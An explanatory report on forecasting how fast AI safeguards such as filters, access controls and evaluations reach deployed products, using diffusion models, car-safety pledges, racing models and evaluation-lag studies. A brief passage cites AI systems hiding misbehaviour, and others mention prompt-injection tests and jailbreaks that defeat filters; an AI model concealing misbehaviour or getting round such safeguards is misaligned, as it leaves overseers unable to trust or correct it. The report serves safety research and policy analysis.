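# Forecasting how fast AI safety controls reach deployed products

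## What it means for a safeguard to reach a product, and how lag is measured

AI forecasting means putting dates and probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns abilities, such as when a system will write large programs unaided or do most paid work as well as a person. Far less attention has gone to when the controls that companies build to contain those abilities will start running in the products customers use.

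A safeguard, or safety control, is a measure that makes harmful use or harmful behaviour of an AI system less likely. The developer, which trains the model (the large neural network that produces the answers), can install one. So can the deployer, which builds the model into a product or uses it in a business. Often one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A bank whose website chatbot runs on another company's model is only a deployer, and it may add its own safeguards or rely on the developer's.

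### Three families of safeguard

Monitoring is automatic or human checking of a system's inputs and outputs while it is in use, with power to block, flag or ban. For example, if a chatbot user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a classifier, usually a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, checks the question and blocks the answer before it appears. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review by an international group of experts, also lists checks on the hardware, the model's internal computations and the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Some agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, show the user a plan and wait for approval, which makes the user the monitor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that content filters are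 very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but that they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. The extra computing is one plausible reason for a developer to have a working filter but not run it everywhere.

Access controls are rules on who may use a model or a feature, such as identity checks, age checks, programmes for vetted users and staged release. Examples include a chatbot that asks for proof of age before it opens an adult feature, and a coding agent that helps with attacks on test systems only after customers prove they are security professionals. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, also classes permissions and sandboxing as access controls. These limit which files, tools or websites an agent may use, so they restrict the model rather than the customer. Anyone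 counting access controls has to decide whether to include them, because including them will make coding agents look much better protected.

Evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, before or after release. Before a coding agent goes on sale, for instance, testers hide an instruction in a web page and check whether the agent obeys it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues report 2025 figures in which attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

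An evaluation protects people only through the decision that follows it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step process. The developer first tests whether a model crosses some threshold of dangerous ability and, if it does, applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did something similar in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons, and all three reported adding stronger protections as a precaution.

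Developers also make models safer during training, by removing dangerous material from the data or teaching the model to refuse. These safeguards are part of the model's parameters, so they reach customers on the same day as the model and have no separate adoption date to forecast.

### The stages of adoption

A safeguard goes through several stages on its way to customers, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

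| Stage | What has happened | Where an outsider might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Researchers describe the method | A paper |
| Promised | The developer says it will use the method | A public pledge or a safety framework |
| Built | Engineers have a working version | Usually nowhere |
| Switched on | It runs in the flagship product | The system card, help pages, refused requests |
| Extended | It runs on every model and way of access | Separate documentation for each, if any |
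| Shown to work | Testers have attacked it and it held | Evaluation reports |
| Kept up | It still runs, and still holds, in later versions | Later system cards, repeat tests |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests it runs and which safeguards each result requires. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. Adoption, in the strict sense, means a safeguard is turned on in a product that customers use, so a promise to add it or a paper describing it does not count.

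Companies' safety documents make it easy to mistake a promised safeguard for one in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points to an appendix in which OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for models with High capability, its label for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI adds that the list should not be taken as definitive or comprehensive for any given launch. The company does commit to having safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model, but this commitment doesn't specify any particular filter or identity check. Treating the appendix as an inventory of ChatGPT's safeguards would therefore mean counting safeguards that OpenAI never committed to using.

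A safeguard that is on in the flagship product may be missing from other routes to the same model. Customers can reach the model through an app, a developer interface that lets other companies' software call it, cloud firms that resell it, and agents built on it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major configuration rather than once per model, because safeguards may differ across access tiers and platforms.

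The clearest procedure for the last two stages in the table is in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Under this procedure, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the ones it plans to use, gathers evidence that they suffice (preferably with outside testers), and plans regular reassessment. The developer then has to argue that the evidence and the plan together are enough. Reassessment is needed because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, so a filter that once worked can fail even if its code hasn't changed.

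### Why the choice of stage decides the speed

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI companies did. Research is often said to take 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, collected 23 papers that measured such delays and found few they could compare. The studies measured from different starting points, such as ethics approval, first publication or the synthesis of a drug, and to different end points. Only one followed research all the way to use in practice.

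Three studies each estimated a lag of 17 years, although they measured different, overlapping parts of the process. *How long does biomedical research take* also notes this coincidence. One of the three studies added up other people's estimates, using a single number for one that was actually a range of 6 to 13 years. Using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

The stages can happen out of order. Morris and colleagues cite a study of heart-attack treatment in which the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs took six years to lead to a standard recommendation, while doctors gave lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Similarly, a company could run a chatbot filter for years before any outsider tests it.

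Measured by company promises, safeguards spread quickly in 2025, when the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled to at least twelve, according to an update by Bengio and colleagues. The same update reports a shortage of shared measures for how safeguards perform in real use, so there is little basis for counting the safeguards shown to work. Forecasts of AI abilities also vary widely with the milestone chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability.

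A shorter delay is not always better. Morris and colleagues argue that some lag is necessary to make sure a new treatment is safe and effective, and complain that the literature treats all of it as waste. Safeguards have side effects too. A filter built in haste can block harmless questions from biologists, and Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that cutting off suspicious users can hinder useful safety research.

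### Adoption lag and coverage

Adoption lag is the time between a stated starting event and adoption:

lag = date of adoption − date of starting event

The meaning of a lag figure depends on the event it is counted from. Counting from a company's promise measures follow-through. This method makes a company look fast if it promises only what it is about to ship, and it gives no figure for a company that promises nothing.

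One way to measure lag is to count the time from the discovery of a dangerous ability until the safeguard is running in the product. The lag is negative if the safeguard was already running when testers found the ability. This measure can also overstate customers' exposure. If a developer finds the ability in March, holds the model back, and releases it in July with the safeguard on, the lag is four months, but no customer had the unprotected version. Recording the release date as well makes such cases identifiable.

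Counting from a rival's adoption measures how quickly a practice spreads between companies, though the rival may itself have been late.

Lag is also hard to measure for safeguards that have not yet reached a product, because only a minimum is known, such as "at least fourteen months". An average that leaves these safeguards out will make the industry look faster than it is, since it omits the slowest cases.

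Coverage is the share of a developer's combinations of model and access route on which a safeguard is active. If a company offers two models through four routes each, and a filter runs on three of the eight combinations, coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%. Weighting the combinations by traffic often gives a quite different figure. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, permanently lower monitoring coverage because the developer cannot monitor copies that run on other people's machines.

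An invented example shows how these measures can give different lags for the same safeguard. Norvane sells a chatbot model called Tern through an app, a developer interface, a cloud reseller and a coding agent. On 1 January 2025, Norvane promises that a classifier against biological-weapons questions will be "live on Tern" by 30 June. On 1 March, its testers find that Tern could help a novice with such weapons. A rival switches on a similar classifier on 1 May. Norvane's classifier goes live in the app on 30 June, in the developer interface on 30 September, and in the cloud version and the coding agent on 31 March 2026.

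| Clock starts at | Months until live in the app | Months until live on all four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Norvane's promise (1 January 2025) | 6 | 15 |
| Dangerous ability found (1 March 2025) | 4 | 13 |
| Rival's adoption (1 May 2025) | 2 | 11 |
| Norvane's own deadline (30 June 2025) | 0 | 9 |

Norvane can truthfully announce that the safeguard came on time, even though it reached customers of the cloud reseller nine months late. Coverage in October 2025 is 50% if each route counts equally. If routes are instead weighted by traffic, and the app carries 30% and the developer interface 50%, coverage is 80%.

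### Forecasts that someone can check

The dispute over Norvane is about what "live on Tern" meant, which nobody had settled in January. A checkable forecast settles such questions beforehand. It has a probability, a date, and resolution criteria, which are the written rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. "Norvane will probably have decent safeguards by the summer" has none of these. A usable version would ask whether, on 30 June 2025, Norvane's public documentation states that the classifier is on by default for all customers in the app, the developer interface, the cloud version and the coding agent. The answer would be no if the documentation exempted any of the four or did not address the question. Covering omissions matters because they are common. Real company commitments are also often too vague to turn into such a rule without a dispute over wording.

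Once the date has passed, the usual mark for a yes/no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

The score is (p − outcome)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The same forecast of the same events can score well or badly depending on the resolution criteria. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to the classifier being live by 30 June, and by then it was live in the app but not on all four routes. If the criteria cover only the app, the outcome is 1 and the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If they require all four routes, the outcome is 0 and the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

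Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. One score is weak evidence of skill, so forecasters use the average over many questions and compare it with a baseline. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If only one safeguard in ten arrives by its date, saying 10% every time averages 0.09 without any insight into particular companies, so a forecaster who claims skill on those questions has to average below 0.09.

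Questions about abilities meet these conditions easily, which largely explains why forecasters have concentrated on them. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, produces a score for each new release, so the question writer need only name the test and a threshold. Safeguards are partly hidden. Bengio and colleagues found in the 2026 report that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. Safeguards also lack a common unit of measurement. GovAI finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or to compare them across models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the data on AI systems that do AI research also consist mainly of capability benchmarks. They think safety is harder to measure than ability, partly because it is hard to tell whether safety is improving when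 a system hides its misbehaviour. Even for abilities, Sarma and colleagues report that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration, that is, whether the events forecasters call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

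## Models of how safety measures spread, and the record of other industries

Marketing researchers have a standard model of how new products spread, and it is the obvious first tool for forecasting the spread of safeguards. Frank Bass published it in 1969 to predict sales of consumer durables such as home freezers. The model assumes that people adopt a product either because of outside pressure, such as an advertisement, a law or a frightening news story, or because they copy those who already have it. For a safeguard, the adopters are companies, and copying means that a company adds an identity check, for example, because its rivals have one.

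### The Bass model

Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The number p stands for outside pressure and q for imitation. Holdouts adopt at the rate p + qF, so the share grows by

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

At the start F is zero, there is nobody to copy, and only p does any work. As F rises imitation takes over, until few holdouts remain and growth slows. The result is an S-shaped curve:

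F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Across many products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38, with time in years. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, e^(−0.43 × 5) is about 0.116 after five years, so F is 0.884 divided by 2.553, or 35%. F reaches 50% after 6.3 years, 84% after ten and 95% after 13. These dates depend heavily on p. Lowering p to 0.01, which is still within the typical range, moves the halfway point from 6.3 years to 9.1.

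A mandate raises p. Suppose a safeguard has followed the curve for five years, and a law then raises p tenfold, to 0.3. A scandal raises p too, but only until the newspapers move on. The table compares the law with a scandal that lifts p to 0.3 for a single year. (The tenfold rise is an assumption, chosen to make the effect visible.)

| Years since introduction | No shock | Mandate from year 5 | Scandal during the sixth year |
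|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 6 | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 57% | 78% | 70% |
| 10 | 84% | 97% | 90% |

The scandal moves the rest of the curve forward by about fifteen months. In the first year, the same scandal would have moved it forward by more than three and a half years, because outside pressure drives nearly all adoption while there are few adopters to copy. Unlike the mandate in the table, a real one has a deadline, and on that date F jumps to 100% among the companies that obey.

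For a safeguard that has barely begun to spread, p and q have to be estimated from other cases. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications of diffusion models from 15 articles and used a Bayesian method to combine the pooled values with data on a new case. Forecasters should probably do the same for safeguards, starting with typical values and correcting them after the first few adoptions. The typical values may underestimate the speed of adoption, though. The marketing scholars Muller and Peres describe a large body of evidence that diffusion has accelerated over time, which appears to conflict with several studies that found p and q constant from one generation of a technology to the next.

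### Automatic braking and the 2016 pledge

Cars offer a test of the model because there are records of how their safety features spread. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body of the US insurance industry, matches the safety features of each car model to national registration records. Automatic emergency braking, for example, applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver does not react in time. According to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), the feature first appeared in the 2006 model year. By the 2015 model year it was standard on 6% of car models and optional on another 33%. By 2023 it was standard on 78%.

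The Bass curve with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 predicts that 77% of models would have standard braking after nine years, but the real share was 6%. With p at about 0.0004 and q at 0.5, the curve passes through both the 2015 and the 2023 figures, but two adjustable numbers will fit almost any two points. This fit also attributes nearly all of the rise after 2015 to carmakers imitating one another, when in fact they had signed an agreement.

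In March 2016 twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make automatic braking standard on virtually all cars and light trucks by the production year beginning 1 September 2022. HLDI's parent, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), brokered the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Trucks between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds had until September 2025, and the companies would report their progress every year (IIHS, 2016).

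In the first report, NHTSA found that only four of the twenty companies had automatic braking as standard on more than half of their 2017 models. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) counted ten companies above 95% and five still below half. Those five then sped up. At the average pace of their first four years, they would have finished the seventh below 90%, but all twenty companies met the target, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reported that Stellantis went from 43% to over 95% in one year. General Motors was at 73% with a year to go and finished at 98%. Anyone forecasting whether companies will meet a deadline should expect a late rush like this and should not read too much into a laggard's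 interim figures.

The target was also fairly easy. A system passed if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said in the Associated Press's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) that with standards this low the agreement would save few lives, if any. IIHS estimated that qualifying systems would cut rear-end crashes by 40%. Both may be right, since low-speed rear-end crashes are common and seldom kill anyone.

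The counting rules also helped carmakers meet their targets. Carmakers reported their own percentages and could leave out cars with manual gearboxes until a later deadline. General Motors met the main target while only 6% of its trucks in the heavier class had the feature, another example of the coverage problem.

Even so, the pledge was much faster than the law. In 2016 NHTSA thought that 2025 was the earliest it could realistically require automatic braking, and that the pledge would therefore save three years. The agency issued its rule in May 2024, but set a deadline of September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s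 Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

The rule is much stricter than the pledge. It requires systems to activate at up to 90 miles per hour and to avoid hitting both vehicles and pedestrians across a range of tests. NHTSA says its preliminary tests of 2025 models show trouble at high speed and in low light. A modest version of automatic braking therefore reached nearly every new car within seven years of the pledge, but twenty years after the first system went on sale, cars still lack a version that stops reliably at night. A forecast of only whether cars "have automatic braking" would miss this difference.

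Some laws change behaviour before they take effect. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, became compulsory in the US from the 2012 model year. *Automakers, safety officials make crash avoidance systems standard by 2022* reports that 41% of new cars had it as standard six years before the deadline, that NHTSA announced its plans in 2007, and that the share was 74% by 2009. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, since the share was already climbing.

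### New products and the installed base

In 2023, when almost every new light vehicle had automatic braking, only 28% of registered vehicles did. HLDI expects that share to reach 51% in 2028 and 95% in 2045, 39 years after the feature first went on sale. Stability control is spreading at a similar pace despite its mandate. It was in 80% of registered vehicles in 2023 and is predicted to reach 95% in 2034, also 39 years after its introduction.

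New car safety features spread slowly mostly because the fleet is replaced slowly. Americans buy about 10 million new passenger cars a year and have some 240 million registered vehicles. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) calculates that even a feature that was standard from its first day would need at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet. Cars also last longer than they used to. The National Safety Council puts the average age of an American passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, up 10% in a decade.

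Calculations based on fleet turnover give good forecasts of how car safety features spread. In December 2019 IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) predicted that 24% of vehicles would have automatic braking in 2023, up from about 5% in 2018, and HLDI's later estimate for that year was 28%. F&I Magazine's *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* (2018) gave 2045 as HLDI's date for reaching 95% of vehicles, and that date has hardly changed since. These forecasts can rely on the steady rate at which people scrap old cars, but decisions inside a handful of AI companies have no such regularity.

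Most AI products do not have an installed base of this kind. When a model runs on its developer's servers, every customer uses the same few copies, and the developer can put a new filter in front of all of them in an afternoon. The 39 years therefore can't be used to forecast how fast controls reach ChatGPT. New cars are a better comparison, because the delay there came from companies' decisions and engineering.

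New safety controls spread more slowly through open-weight models than through the car fleet, because developers can't update downloaded copies and the copies don't wear out. Old copies lose importance only when their users switch to a better model, and a person who wants a model without safeguards has little reason to switch. Products that customers install themselves, such as a coding agent on a laptop, fall between these extremes, as do businesses that keep building on an older version of a model because switching would break their software.

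Web encryption is a software case with both kinds of delay. It prevents anyone on the network from reading or altering a page on its way to the reader. Mozilla measures the share of pages that Firefox users load over encrypted connections. That share was roughly 40% at the end of 2015, two thirds at the end of 2017 and above 80% by late 2020. A Bass curve with p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 matches this closely, rising from 40% to 63% in two years and to 86% after three more.

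That curve, however, has to start in 2010, although website owners could encrypt their pages from the mid-1990s. Most of them didn't for about fifteen years. Then a few organisations that sit between website owners and readers made encryption cheap and put pressure on sites that lacked it. In 2014 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other people's websites, switched it on for about two million sites without charge. At the end of 2015 Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, the digital documents a site needs for encryption. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure". AI has businesses in a similar position, such as the cloud firms that resell models to thousands of deployers. If one of them made a safeguard the default, adoption could jump in a way that no curve fitted to individual deployers would predict.

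### Who pays for a safeguard and who benefits

The Bass model takes the pressure to adopt as given. Explaining where that pressure comes from, or why there might be pressure against adoption, requires a model of incentives. The best known in AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level c and chooses an amount of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the disaster ruins everyone, including the winner.

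How hard the teams race depends on how much they mind losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 is just as happy for its rival to win safely, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

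s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would allow full safety.

Adding teams increases the danger, because the top two then tend to be closer together. *Racing to the precipice* also finds, to its authors' surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut safety.

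This model only partly fits safeguards on commercial products. A filter uses computing power and engineers' time, causes delay, and loses the developer some customers by refusing harmless questions. How much the developer benefits in return depends on the safeguard. A defence against prompt injection protects the customer who bought the coding agent, while a filter against questions about biological weapons mostly protects strangers, and the buyer notices it only when it blocks something they want to do. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner bears the full harm of a disaster it causes, but a company whose chatbot helps a poisoner bears only a small part of the harm, so its incentive may be weaker than in the model.

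Product competition differs from a single race because a company that releases second can still sell its product, and one that releases without a filter can add it later. Competition should delay safeguards most where being first brings a lasting advantage. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, think being first brings such an advantage in AI because users attract more users. They add that a company that can guess its rivals' release dates will treat them as soft deadlines for its own safety tests.

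Evidence from cars supports the other side. Insurers pay for crashes, so they gain from preventing them and have funded research into what works. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a study of Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023, which found that driver-assistance features reduced insurance claims, and reduced them more when the carmaker bundled and updated the features. When the carmakers signed the braking pledge, the chairman of the IIHS board, who ran an insurance company, said wide use would let more insurers explore discounts for equipped cars. Customers also respond, at least to a simple score. The share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by 2 percentage points a year in the institute's oldest crash test and by 6 in a newer one. IIHS attributes the faster rise to ratings having become a marketing tool.

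Pedestrian detection went on sale in 2011, five years after ordinary automatic braking, but by the 2023 model year the two were standard on almost the same share of models, 77% and 78%. A simple theory of incentives predicts that pedestrian detection should lag, because it protects people who did not buy the car. The pledge did not require it, but IIHS had made it a condition of its safety awards, and a carmaker that has already fitted the sensors and brakes can probably add it cheaply.

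Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering wheel, lower claim rates, according to IIHS, but that benefit alone was evidently not enough to make them common. No mandate or industry pledge covered them, and the National Safety Council expects only 16% of registered vehicles to have them by 2029. Critics of the other features, including some in Congress, also complain that the technology makes new cars more expensive, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

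Safety measures in cars seem to have spread mainly because an independent tester with money at stake published its scores. Liability can have some of the same effect, but only where someone can trace the harm. A crash leaves a wreck, a police report and an insurance claim, while a chatbot's answer that helped a forger may leave no evidence that leads back to the model. Insurers and courts are therefore likely to speed up the adoption of safeguards against visible, frequent harms to customers, and to do much less for safeguards against rare catastrophes.

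### How late tests delay safeguards

A company that waits for evidence of danger before it installs a safeguard also has to wait for its tests to find the danger. Bova and colleagues model that delay. They imagine a set of tests ordered by severity along a single scale, with a sensitivity r(y) that measures how readily the tests catch an ability at level y. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test has caught something, so it is a lower bound. If the dangerous threshold is y* and the system has reached the true level y_t, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is

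P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

Only tests whose difficulty falls between the threshold and the system's true level matter here, because passing an easier test doesn't show that the system has crossed the threshold, and the system fails the harder ones.

Suppose danger rises from 0 to 10 by 1 each period, and the threshold is 5. If sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the chance of never detecting the crossing is exp(−2.5), or 8%, and detections come about 1.5 periods late on average. Quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the average lag to half a period.

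If money for difficult tests runs out and sensitivity above level 6 drops to 0.1, the weaker programme misses the crossing 40% of the time. Its average lag falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, but only because the average excludes missed crossings. Bova and colleagues find that even the stronger programme misses the crossing more than 80% of the time if the threshold lies above the level where sensitivity drops.

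If evaluators put all their effort into severe tests, they cannot see danger approaching and have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests near the threshold. They also simulate a market in which competition steadily reduces funding for new tests. The estimates improve for a while because the early funding paid for tests somewhat ahead of the frontier. Then the systems advance beyond those tests, and the estimates become badly wrong just past the threshold, after everyone has come to trust them.

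Poor testing technique, like a small budget, can make a model look less capable than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Anyone relying on the first result would have thought the danger was still a model or two away.

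*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) applied the idea to real data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In METR's data the horizon doubled about every seven months, and Bova extended that trend from 2025 to 2030. In the same data, a task twice as long cost about twice as much to run as a test. A full evaluation in the simulation ranges from tasks the model nearly always completes to tasks it nearly always fails. If the evaluator can't afford them all, it drops the hardest first.

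Because the cost doubles each time task length doubles, the longest tasks use most of the money. Halving the budget removes roughly the top doubling of task length, and a 90% cut removes a little over three doublings. Bova then compared two ways of reading the results, with a danger threshold of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours. The first fits a curve of success against task length and reads the horizon from it. The second adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, similar to the way many evaluations report scores today.

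The fitted curve detected the crossing on time even under large budget cuts. The weighted score did well only with nearly the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late, and in a growing share of runs it did not detect it before 2030. A weighted score cannot reach a threshold that depends on hard tasks if nobody runs them, whereas a curve can extrapolate from easier ones. If that holds outside the simulation, evaluators could remove much of the delay by changing how they analyse results they already have.

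The simulated systems, however, succeed and fail according to exactly the kind of curve that the better method fits, so the method was almost certain to do well. Real systems may not follow that curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the choice of curve among the main sources of uncertainty, and reports that there are only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Bova's threshold is nearly ten times the length of the longest task, so the fitted curve at that point is a guess about tasks that nobody has run.

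The seven-month doubling time is also out of date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, and shows that four reasonable models fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts. A faster trend makes any fixed delay matter more. If a company needs six months to build and switch on a filter, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 over those months at the old rate and by 2.6 at the new one.

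Bova and colleagues concede that the assumptions of their 2024 model are unlikely to hold in practice. The model assumes, for instance, that danger lies on a single scale and that there are no false alarms. They also could not work out the sensitivity implied by published evaluations. The models can show which mistakes cause delay, but they cannot yet supply the number of months a forecast needs.

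### The adaptation buffer

Delays in adopting safety controls matter more when there is little time to prepare, as is the case for many dangerous abilities because AI gets cheaper. The first system with a new ability is usually expensive, and only a few companies have one. Later, better methods and cheaper chips allow many more people to build or run an equivalent system. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the period between the first system and this wider access.

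During the buffer, safeguards on a few hosted products cover nearly everyone who could use the ability, so filters at three companies may be enough. After it ends, determined attackers can avoid the filters by downloading a model with the ability, and protection against them has to come from outside the AI system, for example from patched software or from laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Safeguards on the big products are still worth having, since most people will keep using those products.

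A rough calculation shows how lag uses up the buffer:

protected time = buffer − time to detect the ability − time to install the safeguard

Suppose there is a buffer of twelve months in which a safeguard could cover almost everyone. If a developer takes three months to detect the ability and six to install the safeguard, the safeguard is in place for only the last three months of the buffer. If cuts to the testing budget double the detection time, it is in place for none of the buffer. If the developer installs the safeguard before release, as a precaution, it is in place for all twelve months.

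The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. If the price of a given ability drops by a factor k each year, it takes ln(C/c)/ln(k) years to fall from C to c. A drop from 100 million dollars to 1 million takes about 4.2 years if prices fall threefold a year and two years if they fall tenfold. In practice this is an upper limit, because the buffer can end in a day if a developer publishes the weights of a model that has the ability, or if someone steals them.

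Barnett and Thiergart discuss a "safety buffer", the gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability itself. It is easy to confuse with the adaptation buffer, but it comes earlier. Company safety frameworks often rely on a safety buffer, with the developer testing for a milder ability and expecting to see it first. Barnett and Thiergart object that abilities do not have to arrive in that order, and that the warning and the danger could appear in the same model. A developer that waits for the warning would then start work on its safeguard after the adaptation buffer had begun.

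### Few adopters and active opponents

The Bass model describes adoption in large populations, but only about a dozen companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. With twelve possible adopters, each decision changes F, the share that has adopted, by more than eight percentage points. Even if each company independently had exactly a 50% chance of adopting by some date, the actual share would often fall anywhere between 35% and 65%. Imitation widens that range because companies then tend to act together. For a group this small, forecasting each company separately, using what is known about its products and promises, is usually better.

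The curve also never goes down. This assumption does little harm in forecasts for vehicles, because carmakers do not remove the brakes from cars they have sold. But an AI company can switch off a filter as quickly as it switched it on, perhaps because users complained or computing power was short, and outsiders may not find out for months. Forecasts for AI safeguards therefore need a rate of removal as well as a rate of adoption, and the history of car features cannot provide the removal rate.

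Vehicle records can help forecast when companies will install a safeguard, but estimating when it will stop working requires data on attacks against it. Pedestrians don't try to defeat automatic brakes, so a braking system that passed its test in 2016 will, with maintenance, stop a car just as well today. An AI filter that once worked, however, can be defeated by a new jailbreak.

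## Company promises compared with later conduct

A company that promises a safeguard by a certain date is making a forecast, and it knows more than any outside forecaster about how far its engineers have got and when the next model will ship. It can also improve its odds by assigning more people to the work. Forecasters could use the promised dates as their own if companies nearly always kept such promises, but companies also make promises to reassure customers or to persuade governments that a law is unnecessary, so a promise may be more optimistic than what the company privately expects.

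### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protecting model weights (parameters) from theft, marking AI-generated sound and images, and reporting each model's abilities and risks.

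Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text of the eight commitments. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned the point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

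The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 of the 30, and Apple met the fewest, with four. However, Apple had only five months to act, while the first signatories had seventeen. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. Half of them made no audio or image models and so passed most of these indicators automatically, but the eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the 17% fits the company scores. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

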